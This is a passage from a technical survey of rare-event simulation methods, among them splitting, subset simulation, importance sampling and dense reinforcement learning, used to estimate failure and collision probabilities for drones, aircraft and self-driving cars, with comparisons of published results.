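6. Estimate how much z fell in this stage, and repeat from step 2 until a preset share of the runs fail.

The failure probability is the product of all the stage ratios and the final share of failing runs. For the ratio in step 6, the method compares the populations before and after the stage:

z_k / z_(k−1) = E_(k−1)[√(q_k/q_(k−1))] / E_k[√(q_(k−1)/q_k)]

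Both averages measure overlap with a "bridge" distribution halfway between the two populations. If the populations have little overlap, a few runs dominate the averages and the ratio becomes unreliable. The flows address this by mapping both populations to nearly the same Gaussian before the comparison. The method also runs the Hamiltonian steps in this transformed space, where long, curved failure regions are easier to explore. Training the flows requires no extra simulation.

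Sinha and colleagues prove that the number of stages K grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, and that the squared relative error is at most about 2KD/N. N is the population size, and D measures how poorly neighbouring stages overlap, with 1 meaning perfect overlap. The drone would need about 21 stages. With D = 2, which is cautious for that problem, a population of 1,000 would give a relative error of at most 29% from about 211,000 simulations. That is far fewer than the ten million flights in the NASA experiment, though each simulation would also have to return a gradient.

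The proof assumes a very large population and chains that have mixed thoroughly. A chain stuck in one corridor violates the second assumption. Using 1,000 runs helps because they start out in all directions, but resampling can still eliminate a failure mode if few runs are near it at an early stage.

The experiments covered six problems, with about 70,000 to 110,000 simulations per trial and ten trials each. The table gives relative errors, computed as the square root of the published mean squared errors:

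| Test problem | Failure probability | Naive Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Bridge sampling without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable formula | 3.6 × 10^-6 | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 1.6 × 10^-5 | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, stronger thrusters | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, weaker thrusters | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
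| Racing driver A | about 2.5 × 10^-5 | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing driver B | about 9.5 × 10^-6 | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Other researchers had formally verified the hill-climbing car's neural network controller for a range of starting positions, always at zero speed. When Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, the controller missed its target score in 16 of every million runs. The starting conditions that lead to failure form a thin, curved region. Splitting and plain bridge sampling did worse there than naive Monte Carlo, and only bridge sampling with flows did better.

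In the rocket problem, 100 random variables describe the gusts during a 20-second descent, and the rocket fails if it lands more than 15 metres from the centre of the pad. The flows made little difference for the stronger rocket, where the errors were 10% with them and 11% without. With only ten trials, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The two racing drivers are neural networks that steer from images. Their average scores are almost identical, at 903 and 899, but driver A is about 2.6 times as likely to score disastrously on a random track. The reference values for the drivers come from only two million naive runs, which produced about 50 failures for A and 19 for B. That is too few to tell whether the estimates were consistently too high or too low, so the table shows only their spread.

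None of these failure probabilities is below 10^-6. The theory predicts that the advantage over counting keeps growing as failures become rarer, but these experiments don't test that prediction anywhere near 10^-11.

### What gradients add

The Metropolis chain in the NASA method changes all the disturbances at random. When there are many disturbances, most of these changes make a run less likely or turn it into a safe one, so the chain has to take small steps and moves slowly. A differentiable simulator can calculate how every disturbance affects the distance to failure in one backward pass, and a chain can use this to propose better changes. This requires access to the simulator's code, so the tester can no longer treat the system as a black box.

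Delecki and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in this way on three systems. They smoothed the boundary between safe and failing runs, because a sharp boundary has no useful gradient. For an inverted pendulum, 98% of the sampled runs failed, compared with 0.3% for naive Monte Carlo. The figures were 78% and 0.05% for a car approaching a pedestrian, and 16% and 0.003% for the lunar lander. Gradients take time to compute, so the number of failures found per second rose by a smaller factor, between about 2 and 9.

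The samples also covered more kinds of failure. The other methods found only collisions caused by errors in the car's sensors, whereas the gradient method also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course. In the lander's most likely failure, the altimeter first reads slightly low, then reads high just when the lander should increase thrust. As with the multirotor, these samples describe the failures but don't give their probability.

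In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) compared chains with and without gradients in a method that finds failures and then adjusts the controller to prevent them. Gradients sped up convergence on problems without a camera, such as drone formations in wind. They were less reliable when the controller used camera images, because an object passing in front of another changes the image abruptly, which can make the calculated gradient very noisy. An existing method that only followed the gradient lost its advantage on those problems. The chains were less affected because the acceptance step rejects many of the bad moves proposed using a noisy gradient.

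## Mid-air and lane-change collisions: splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting, which Sinha and colleagues compared with neural bridge sampling, needs neither gradients nor a trained proposal. It draws runs from the nominal model and copies the ones that get closer to failure. In *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis for Large Scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2007), Blom, Bakker and Krystul used it to estimate how often two aircraft would collide if aircraft had to maintain their own separation. Ordinary splitting had worked for encounters in which danger builds up gradually, but it failed for this one, where collisions came from rare equipment faults, so they had to change the method.

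### Running, counting and copying

The tester first defines nested levels of danger, the last of which is failure itself. For two aircraft, the levels can be shrinking distances between them. A run can't reach a level without passing through all the earlier ones, so the failure probability is a product:

p = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_m

Here p_k is the probability that a run reaches level k, given that it has reached level k − 1. Eleven levels with a probability of 0.1 each give p = 10^-11, yet counting can measure every one of the eleven factors. The method works in cycles:

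1. Start N runs from the nominal model, and stop each one when it reaches the first level or runs out of time.
2. Count the share that reached the level. This is the estimate of p_1.
3. Discard the other runs and save the complete state of the successful ones.
4. Copy the saved states until there are N again, then continue every copy toward the next level with fresh random disturbances.
5. Repeat up to the last level and multiply the shares.

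If 1,000 of 10,000 runs reach a level, each of those 1,000 gets ten copies, which have the same history up to that point and then evolve differently. In much of the literature, the runs are called particles and the scheme an interacting particle system, because copies of successful particles replace unsuccessful ones.

The shares depend on one another because the runs that survive one level supply the starting states for the next. Their product is still an unbiased estimate of p if a run's future depends only on its saved state. That state must therefore include everything that can affect what happens next, such as positions, speeds, equipment faults and a pilot's pending reaction. A black-box simulator must be able to save and restore all of this, or replay the same random seeds up to the moment of copying, as adaptive stress testing does.

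### How many runs it takes

If all runs that arrive at a level have the same chance of going on to fail, the relative variance of the estimate is

V = Σ (1 − p_k) / (N p_k), summed over the m levels

Each term is the relative variance of a naive Monte Carlo estimate of p_k from N runs. With eleven levels and every p_k equal to 0.1, each term is 9/N and the total is 99/N, so 10,000 runs per level give a relative error of about 10%. That takes 110,000 runs in all, most of which cover only part of an encounter. Naive Monte Carlo would need 10^13 runs for the same relative error.

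Lagnoux and Lezaud (2018), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, recommend giving all levels the same probability and making 1/p_k copies of each run that arrives. With fewer copies the population dwindles, and with more it grows exponentially. The number of levels matters much less, as long as there are enough of them. For p = 10^-11 and levels of equal probability, the formula gives:

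| Levels | Probability of each | Runs per level for 10% relative error | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive Monte Carlo) | 10^-11 | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| 2 | 3 × 10^-6 | 63 million | 126 million |
| 4 | 0.002 | 225,000 | 900,000 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 9,900 | 109,000 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 6,200 | 99,000 |
| 37 | 0.5 | 3,600 | 135,000 |

Levels that give every stage the same probability get closer together as the drop grows, because each extra metre is rarer than the last. For the drifting drone, they are at drops of 2.9, 5.2, 6.9, 8.3, 9.5, 10.6, 11.6, 12.5, 13.4, 14.2 and 15.0 metres. Three evenly spaced levels at 5, 10 and 15 metres would give stage probabilities of 0.013, 0.0003 and 0.0000025, leaving nearly all the difficulty in the final stage.

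### Setting the levels during the simulation

Usually nobody knows the right spacing between levels in advance. Subset simulation, which civil engineers developed to study how structures fail in earthquakes, uses the runs themselves to set each level. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (Mishra, Maskell and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to aircraft that come too close together. With a level probability of 0.1, for example, the method draws 1,000 runs from the nominal model and keeps the 100 closest to failure. The furthest of those 100 sets the first level. Each of the 100 then starts a Metropolis chain of ten runs, which rejects any candidate further from failure than this level, and the chains together restore the population to 1,000. The procedure repeats until at least 100 runs fail. If that happens after ten levels, the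 estimate is 0.1^10 times the share of the last population that fails.

The chains change whole disturbance sequences instead of continuing a run from the middle. This suits the drone better because a single one-second step can skip several of the later levels, and a flight copied after the fifth step has no steps left in which to differ from the original.

The same property helps when the danger comes from a run's starting conditions. Mishra and colleagues point out that copying runs partway gains nothing over naive Monte Carlo if the trajectories are nearly deterministic. The landing aircraft in gusts is an intermediate case, because copies of a landing can meet different gusts but all have the same starting offset. Subset simulation can vary both the offset and the gusts.

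Neighbouring runs in a chain resemble each other, so the real error is larger than the formula for V gives. Setting the levels from the same runs that estimate p also adds a small bias, which shrinks as the population grows. In other fields, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) developed their directional version of subset simulation for reliability analysis, and López (2026) applied sequential Monte Carlo, the wider family that includes splitting, to network resilience.

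### What a poor choice of levels costs

The formula for V assumes that everyone who reaches a level is in equal danger. Two aircraft that are 5 nautical miles apart may be converging or flying away from each other, and a level that uses only distance treats them alike. Lagnoux and Lezaud derive the extra variance this causes. If each level starts N runs on average, their result becomes

V = Σ (1 + c_k²) (1 − p_k) / (N p_k)

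Here c_k measures how much the probability of eventually failing varies among the runs that reach level k. It is the standard deviation of that probability divided by its mean. If only one in 100 of those runs has any chance of failing, c_k² is 99, and the level contributes 100 times as much variance as it would if all of them were equally likely to fail. One such level among the eleven would raise the number of runs needed roughly tenfold.

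With ideal levels, c_k would be zero everywhere. Finding them would require knowing the probability of failure from every state of the simulator, which is more than the tester is trying to estimate. A better distance measure brings the levels closer to ideal, for instance by using the aircraft's predicted positions as well as their current ones.

A bad measure can also make the procedure miss a route to failure. If the most dangerous runs look unremarkable at first, few or none of them may survive the early rounds of copying. Repeating the procedure can then give similar estimates that are all too low, as can happen with a proposal distribution that misses a failure mode. Blom, Ma and Bakker (2018), in *Interacting Particle System-based Estimation of Reach Probability*, recall that early studies of air traffic needed very large populations to avoid depletion, which occurs when nearly all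 the runs descend from a few ancestors.

### Two aircraft flying head-on

Blom and colleagues studied an encounter in which two aircraft start about 250 kilometres apart at the same altitude and fly straight toward each other, each at 240 metres per second. They would meet after just under nine minutes, and each simulation lasts ten minutes. The model covers navigation, communication, the onboard systems that detect and resolve conflicts, and the crews. The table gives the eight levels and the share of runs that passed each one in the first of ten repetitions. The first three levels use predicted positions.

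| Level | Horizontal separation (nautical miles) | Vertical separation (feet) | Time ahead | Share that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 8 minutes | 0.993 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.5 minutes | 0.295 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.5 minutes | 0.040 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,000 | now | 0.00027 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1,000 | now | 0.206 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 500 | now | 0.427 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 250 | now | 0.855 |
| 8 (collision) | 0.054 | 131 | now | 0.810 |

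The product is 1.93 × 10^-7. The average over ten repetitions was 1.9 × 10^-7 per encounter, with a standard deviation of 4%. Naive Monte Carlo would need about three billion encounters to match that accuracy, whereas each repetition used a population of 20,000.

Almost all the protection against collision acts before the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other. About 6% of encounters that get this close end in a collision. The rate is high because whatever stopped the aircraft from turning away earlier is usually still present.

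These results come from a modified method. With ordinary splitting, the share at level 4 was typically zero, and so was the estimate.

### When danger comes from a sudden fault

Splitting suits the drone's slow descent because a drone that has already lost 9 metres is far more likely than others to lose 15. An equipment fault has no such early sign. An aircraft whose communication has failed can be as far from the other aircraft as one whose communication works, so early levels based on distance do little to select it for copying.

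The shares in the table explain the zeros. About three runs in a million reach level 4. If nearly all of them have a communication fault from the start, an ordinary population of 20,000 would include such a run in only about one attempt in 16. The other 15 attempts would have nothing useful to copy. In the variance formula, if one run in 100,000 has the fault and only those runs can collide, c_k² at the first level is about 100,000, so the tester would need about as many runs as it takes to see the fault by chance.

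Blom and colleagues solved this by making the faults common and correcting for it with weights, as in importance sampling. The model has far too many combinations of working and failed components to treat each one separately, so they sorted them into four groups, according to whether global communication was up or down and whether the decision-making loop of one aircraft was. Their method then does the following:

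- It starts 5,000 runs in each group, with weights that reflect how likely the group really is.
- At every one-second step, it moves a run to each of the other three groups with probability 0.001, and multiplies the run's weight by the ratio of the true probability to the artificial one.
- Within the chosen group, it draws the detailed state of the equipment from the true probabilities.
- At each level, it adds up the weights of the runs that arrive, instead of counting them, and then restores every group to 5,000 runs.

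The artificial moves between groups are called importance switching. The last step matters as much as the switching because it prevents a rare group from disappearing between levels.

Encounters in which global communication was down but decision-making worked contributed 98.4% of the collision probability. Those with only the decision-making loop down contributed 1.1%, and those with both working contributed 0.5%. Blom and colleagues then made the systems that support self-separation 100 times more dependable, and the collision probability fell 100-fold, to about 2 × 10^-9. If the 1.6% from encounters with communication working had not depended on equipment, the probability could have fallen only about 40-fold, so equipment faults probably caused most of that share too.

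The result also means that the collision estimate is roughly proportional to the assumed fault rate. If the true rate were ten times higher, the collision probability would also be about ten times higher, even if the splitting worked well.

### Finding the faults that matter

Before forming the groups, the tester has to know which faults could matter. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Rare Accidents in Complex Systems*, Romani de Oliveira, Musiak and Balvedi give the same warning about rare system states that sequential Monte Carlo may neglect. Their algorithm uses a general-purpose optimisation technique to search for the combinations that contribute most to an accident.

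Another option is to run splitting separately for each combination of faults. Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues do this in *Close proximity and collision risk assessment of drones and urban air mobility* for failures that affect a whole region, such as the loss of satellite navigation. Two systems that can each work or fail give four combinations. They estimate the risk in each, multiply it by the probability of that combination, and add the results. This is simpler than importance switching and shows directly how dangerous each fault is. But the number of combinations doubles with each added system, so ten systems would need 1,024 separate estimates.

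A published example of splitting, with air taxis near Paris, is not a hard test of the method. It simulated 360,000 flights and estimated about one collision per 10,000, so naive Monte Carlo with the same number of flights would have produced around 36 collisions.

### A better design and more aircraft

In a later European project, Blom and Bakker's *Final Report on Monte Carlo speed-up studies* (2011) applied splitting to a more advanced design, in which aircraft plan conflict-free routes well ahead and broadcast them. The new planning removed nearly all predicted conflicts, so levels based on predictions no longer divided the approach to a collision into useful stages. Blom and Bakker replaced the eight old levels with thirteen, all based on current distance and starting at 6 nautical miles. A tester who improves a system may therefore have to choose new levels before comparing the new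 version with the old one. Blom and Bakker suggest using ordinary simulation to place the early levels, since it measures common events in more detail.

For two aircraft, they again used importance switching and varied how dependable the equipment was. The lowest probability they estimated was 1.4 × 10^-10, only 14 times the drone's failure probability. Ten repetitions with 80,000 runs each took one hour on two computers. By their calculation, naive Monte Carlo would have needed 70 billion runs and about three and a half years for a similar estimate, which makes splitting 30,000 times faster. They did not check the estimate at that probability directly, but they did compare splitting with 28 million naive runs for more common events with the standard equipment.

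Naive Monte Carlo did better than splitting in a scenario with eight aircraft, which start on a circle 320 kilometres across and all head for the opposite side. Splitting has to keep the complete state of every run in memory, including each aircraft's record of the others' planned routes, and this limited the population to 15,000 runs. Naive Monte Carlo can discard each run once it ends, so it was able to complete 14 million.

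The comparison was unequal because the naive runs took 207 hours, while the twelve repetitions of splitting took 7.5 hours. The splitting also lacked importance switching, which nobody had yet extended to more than two aircraft. Saving random seeds instead of complete states would reduce the memory needed but would require simulating the early part of each run again.

Blom and Bakker also reused the naive runs to estimate the effect of better equipment. They sorted the dangerous events by cause and gave those due to faulty equipment a hundredth of their original weight. This avoided another 207 hours of simulation, but it works only for kinds of events that occurred in the original runs.

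In simulations of dense random traffic, at three and six times the 2005 level, splitting never produced a case in which two aircraft came closer than 2 nautical miles. This is weak evidence about collisions, because Blom and Bakker expected equipment faults to become important at some lower probability, and ordinary splitting is poor at finding cases that involve such faults.

### Two cars moving into the same lane

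*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies splitting to two self-driving cars on a three-lane road. The cars drive in the outer lanes at 20 metres per second and start moving into the same gap in the middle lane. One car can detect the other's manoeuvre once they are close enough, and without this ability they would collide. After a random delay, usually of less than a second, that car calculates the time to collision and returns to its lane if it is ten seconds or less.

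Because both cars move, the levels move with them. Each car has six nested ellipses around it, from twice the size of the tightest ellipse that encloses the car down to that ellipse itself. The cars reach a level when their ellipses of that size overlap, and an overlap of the smallest pair counts as a collision. Each estimate used 100 runs per level and averaged 100 repetitions. A further ellipse, which Zaker and colleagues varied, sets how close the cars must be for detection:

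| Size of detection ellipse (tightest ellipse = 1) | Collision probability, splitting | Collision probability, naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10^-4 | 1.8 × 10^-4 |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10^-5 | 7.9 × 10^-5 |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10^-6 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10^-6 | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10^-7 | 0 |

Enlarging the detection ellipse by about 10% reduced the estimated collision probability by a factor of 350. The two methods agree closely where collisions are common enough to count.

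The zeros from naive Monte Carlo don't confirm the splitting estimates, and one of them is hard to reconcile with the splitting estimate for the same setting. The two non-zero naive results look like 180 and 79 collisions in a million runs. If the third setting also had a million runs, we would expect about eight collisions at the splitting estimate of 7.6 × 10^-6, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 2,000. Either that setting had fewer runs or the splitting estimate is too high.

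The levels were also less efficient than they could have been. With the largest detection ellipse, the first two levels lie outside it, and nearly every run reaches them because neither car has yet had a reason to turn back. The other four levels therefore account for the whole factor of 5.4 × 10^-7, or about 0.027 each if it is divided equally. Even then, the formula for V gives a relative error of 12% after 100 repetitions, and an unequal division would make the error larger.

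In this model, a reaction delay of more than 3.2 seconds has a probability of about 7 × 10^-7, close to the lowest collision estimate, so slow reactions may well cause many of the collisions. Splitting fails on sudden events, but it can handle these delays because the danger grows while the car fails to react, and the simulator redraws the remaining delay each time it continues a run from a new level. Copies of a car that has not yet reacted can therefore react at different times. If the simulator fixed the whole delay at detection, every later copy would inherit it, and splitting would depend on drawing a very long delay by chance.

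## Driving software in simulated traffic

For a self-driving car, most of the random input comes from other road users, who, unlike gusts, react to what the car does. If it brakes, the driver behind may brake too, change lanes or fail to notice. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, write the nominal probability of a run as

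P(x) = P(s_0) × P(u_0 | s_0) × P(u_1 | s_1) × ... × P(u_T | s_T)

Here s_k is the state at step k (the positions and speeds of all the vehicles), and u_k is the set of manoeuvres the surrounding vehicles make. The rule for how drivers respond, P(u | s), stays the same between versions of the driving software, but the situations they respond to change. For example, a car that stays out of blind spots will meet fewer dangerous lane changes.

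### Learning a traffic model from recordings

Researchers learn the nominal model from data because no physical law gives the probability that a driver changes lanes. O'Kelly and colleagues used videos of traffic on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. They trained one neural network to drive and another to distinguish its actions from those of the recorded drivers. The driving network received a reward when the other network classified its actions as human. This tends to work better than training a network only to copy the recorded actions, because such a network performs poorly in situations the recordings don't contain, and accidents often start in those situations.

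They trained several driving networks this way and fitted a Gaussian distribution to their weights. Each simulated run draws 404 weights from that distribution, and these determine how the surrounding cars drive for the whole run. If the draw produces aggressive drivers, they stay aggressive, so the cars' behavior in the nominal model is correlated over time.

The variation in driving style comes from differences between trained networks, which may not match the differences between human drivers. A mismatch would matter most for rare accidents, which depend on the extremes of the distribution.

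### Time to collision

These studies usually base the distance to failure on time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and travelling 5 metres per second faster is 4 seconds from a collision. Two cars side by side at the same speed are much closer together but not on course to collide, so this measure does not treat closeness alone as dangerous. A run counts as a failure if its time to collision ever falls below a chosen threshold.

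O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car under test and stopped the simulation on impact, so even a crash had a time to collision above zero. This time was shorter for sideswipes than for front or rear collisions. A very low threshold therefore biases the count towards sideswipes, which may not be the worst crashes.

### The cross-entropy method

O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the failure probability with importance sampling, using the cross-entropy method to find a proposal distribution. The method approaches failure in stages:

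1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, which at the start is the nominal model.
2. Take the most dangerous 1% of the batch and use the time to collision that separates them from the rest as a temporary failure threshold. If this is already below the real threshold, use the real one.
3. Give each run below the threshold its importance-sampling weight.
4. Fit a new proposal to the weighted runs and blend it with the old one, so that a single unusual batch can't move it too far.
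5. After a fixed number of batches, draw a final sample from the best proposal and use it to estimate p.

In the drifting drone example, the method needs only three rounds if it adjusts only the average disturbance, uses large batches and skips the blending. The temporary limit is a drop of 5.2 metres in the first round and 11.2 metres in the second, and the third round can use the real limit of 15 metres. The proposal's average drop per step starts at zero and rises after each round, to 1.2, 2.3 and then 3.1 metres, close to the ideal of 3.

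The highway test had six cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of road, five of them driven by the traffic model. The method could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds as well as the network weights. It learned to box in the car under test and to make the cars behind it about 20% faster.

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two driving systems, one that relied mainly on lidar (laser range-finding) and one that also used camera images. The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo, with the largest gains for the rarest events. From 1.3 million naive runs, they estimated a probability of 1.2 × 10^-5 that the lidar system's time to collision would fall below 0.14 seconds. With 100,000 runs each, the standard error was 0.9 × 10^-5 for the cross-entropy method and 1.4 × 10^-5 for naive Monte Carlo.

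This comparison leaves out the 100 batches of 5,000 runs used to find the proposal. Naive Monte Carlo with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 0.45 × 10^-5, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The cross-entropy method did better on the camera system, where the search took 20,000 runs and the final sample 50,000. At the lowest threshold, its standard error was 1.8 × 10^-5, compared with about 3.9 × 10^-5 for naive Monte Carlo with the same total number of runs.

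Seven of the eight published cross-entropy estimates are lower than the naive estimates they can be compared with. This is what one would expect if the proposals missed some kinds of failure, though the evidence is weaker than it seems because the estimates come from overlapping sets of failures. O'Kelly and colleagues also restricted the search, letting the average of each network weight shift by at most 0.01. This kept the simulated drivers realistic and the importance weights stable, but it probably also limited the speed-up.

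### A driver-assistance product

A year later, Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a highway driver-assistance system that people can install in their own cars. At the time, more than 4,500 vehicles used it, and it had driven over 10 million miles. They connected its software to a driving simulator and forced its components to run in a fixed order, which made runs easier to repeat. Each run lasted up to ten seconds and included five other cars and random weather.

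The researchers found failures with multilevel splitting instead of the cross-entropy method, then trained a normalizing flow on those failures and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. A run failed if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. This happened in about one run in 10,000, or once per 1,250 miles at the simulated speeds. The rate applies only to highway driving with five cars nearby.

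Splitting alone reduced the variance up to tenfold for the rarest events, but naive Monte Carlo was more efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. With the flow, the variance was about 100 times lower than with naive Monte Carlo, even after counting the runs used for splitting. The reference value came from about 160,000 naive runs, which would contain only around 16 failures, so its relative error is about 25%.

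The failures fell into four groups, each pairing direct sunlight or rain with a low or high speed difference between the cars. Sunlight and rain last for the whole run, so they can impair the camera at every step. In one crash, sunlight blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have revealed the problem.

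Some of these crashes might not happen on the road. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot use to help detect vehicles, and Norden and colleagues did not model the system that disengages when the driver stops paying attention.

### Changing traffic only at critical moments

The studies so far used short runs with a few cars. Importance weights get more uneven as runs get longer, and in traffic each step also involves many vehicles. In the traffic model of Feng and colleagues, each vehicle chooses one of 33 manoeuvres every tenth of a second, either a left or right lane change or one of 31 accelerations.

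A 400-metre run at 30 metres per second has about 130 steps. Suppose a proposal alters the choices of ten cars at every step, and each altered choice multiplies the weight by an independent factor with a relative variance of 1%. The weight of the whole run then has a relative variance of 1.01^1300 − 1, or about 400,000. For a 25-kilometre drive, it is about 10^360.

Feng and colleagues avoid this by leaving nearly all the manoeuvres unchanged. An unchanged manoeuvre has the same probability under the nominal model and the proposal, so it contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the likelihood ratio. The proposal changes the behaviour of one vehicle, and only at moments when that vehicle could cause a crash. If a drive has 20 such moments, the relative variance in the example falls to 0.22.

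To find those moments, the method gives every possible manoeuvre a criticality score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, who continue this line of work, define it as

V(u | s) = P(u | s) × P(crash | s, u)

The first factor is the chance that a human driver would make the manoeuvre. The second is the chance that it would lead to a crash, estimated using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. A vehicle's criticality is the sum of its manoeuvres' scores, and the method selects the vehicle with the highest criticality.

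A neural network then sets the probability that the vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose a human driver would cut in with probability 0.0001 and the network raises this to 0.01. If the vehicle cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01. If it doesn't, the weight is multiplied by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01.

### Training on critical moments

Rarity also makes the network hard to train. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each action according to how the run ended. If a run of 130 steps ends in a crash, perhaps three of the steps affected the outcome, but the other 127 also change the network. Those changes cancel out only over a very large number of runs. According to *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), the variance of the training signal grows exponentially with the rarity of safety-critical data.

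Dense reinforcement learning drops the steps in the training data where the choice of manoeuvre makes no difference to the expected outcome, and connects the remaining steps as if they had followed one another. In practice, Feng and colleagues identify the steps to drop using an approximate measure of whether a crash could happen within the next second.

Feng and colleagues prove that dropping these steps leaves the average training signal unchanged and never increases its variance. If the steps kept are no noisier than those dropped, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of steps kept. They argue that this condition holds early in training, when ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck.

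The idea was tested by training a network to cause crashes using the eight nearest cars. The dense method discarded 80.5% of runs completely and 99.3% of all steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

Estimating a crash rate requires a different reward, because a network that simply causes as many crashes as possible can be a poor proposal. Feng and colleagues derived the reward from the variance of the estimate. A run without a crash earns zero, and a run with one earns

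−W_π(x) × W_b(x)

Here W_π is the run's weight under the proposal being trained, and W_b is its weight under the distribution that generated the training data. The penalty is largest for crashes that the proposal makes too rare, so training raises their probability.

The training data come from a fixed rule that makes the dangerous manoeuvre with probability 0.01 at each critical moment. When Feng and colleagues let the network generate its own data, it caused more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate. This happened because a network can reduce its penalty by avoiding crashes that have large weights, and those crashes then disappear from its training data.

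### Speed-ups in simulation

Feng and colleagues compared the number of runs needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 30 crashes for this, from which one can work out the crash probability in each test:

| Simulated drive | Approximate crash probability per run | Runs with naive Monte Carlo | Runs with the trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
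| 400 m, two lanes | 1.6 × 10^-7 | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 4 km, three lanes | 3 × 10^-6 | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km, three lanes | 2 × 10^-5 | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 3 × 10^-6 | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

The speed-up barely changes between 400 metres and 4 kilometres and is still nearly a thousandfold at 25 kilometres, which a method that altered every step could not achieve.

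The 400-metre test has the best evidence. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million simulations in ordinary traffic, with about 37 crashes, and 3.15 million in the trained traffic, with about 10,000 crashes. After weighting, the crash rates, the mix of crash types and the speed differences at impact all agreed to within the precision of the estimates.

The table does not include the computation used to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. But a tester can reuse the trained network on several systems. The same trained traffic gave a speed-up of about 1,000 on a different driving model without retraining.

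### A real car among simulated vehicles

Feng and colleagues also used the method on two test tracks in Michigan, a 4-kilometre highway loop and an urban course. A real Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove alone on the track while a simulator generated the surrounding traffic. The car reported its position by radio and received the positions of the virtual vehicles, so it could brake or swerve to avoid them without risking a real collision.

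The estimates reached the target precision after 156 runs on the highway and 117 on the urban course. Naive Monte Carlo would have needed about 25 million and 21 million runs, so the speed-up was over 100,000 times. This is not directly comparable with the speed-ups in simulation, because Feng and colleagues switched to simpler traffic models. Even with the trained traffic, the standard models would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group.

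With so few runs, the reported precision is less certain than it looks. As with the landing aircraft, the error bar does not account for kinds of crash missing from the sample. Stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough also makes the sample more likely to understate the variance. Checking the estimate directly is impractical because it would take 20 million laps.

The car received the virtual vehicles' positions directly instead of detecting them with its sensors. The test therefore covered the car's decisions and physical handling, but not its ability to detect other vehicles. Sunlight like that in the OpenPilot crashes could not have caused a failure in this test.

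### Matching simulated traffic to crash records

*TeraSim* (2025) is a traffic simulator that uses the same technique of making dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. In one continuous drive, it can produce sequences of unlikely events that would take far longer to appear in ordinary simulation. Liu and colleagues used it in 2026 to test a newer version of Autoware.

Liu and colleagues also added human errors to the nominal model to correct its crash rate. Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so a model learned from them can imitate everyday behaviour well and still have the wrong crash rate. At each step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. Each oversight lasts for several steps, which adds another source of time correlation to the model.

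Each type of error contributes to several types of crash. Liu and colleagues compare the simulated number of crashes of each type with real records, then adjust the probability of each error to reduce the total mismatch. They assume that doubling an error's probability doubles the number of crashes it causes. This is only roughly true, so they limit each adjustment to a factor of two, rerun the simulation and repeat.

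In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 × 10^-6 times per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10^-6 in Michigan crash records. The close match is weak evidence that the model is realistic, because they had tuned it to crash records. It is also little evidence of how people behave around an automated car, which may brake or hesitate in ways human drivers don't expect.

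Autoware crashed 3.01 × 10^-3 times per mile, about 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. That is one crash in about 330 miles, so 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would have been enough to measure the rate to within 10%. The study shows how to run such an evaluation, but crashes were too frequent for it to be a demanding test of rare-event estimation. In separate tests of fixed scenarios, Autoware passed 6 of 14, and it hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs.

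It did find faults that are hard to anticipate. In one small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck when another vehicle entered at a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, the car stopped in an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because the car's prediction software did not account for traffic signals.

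### Using cheap simulations to choose expensive ones

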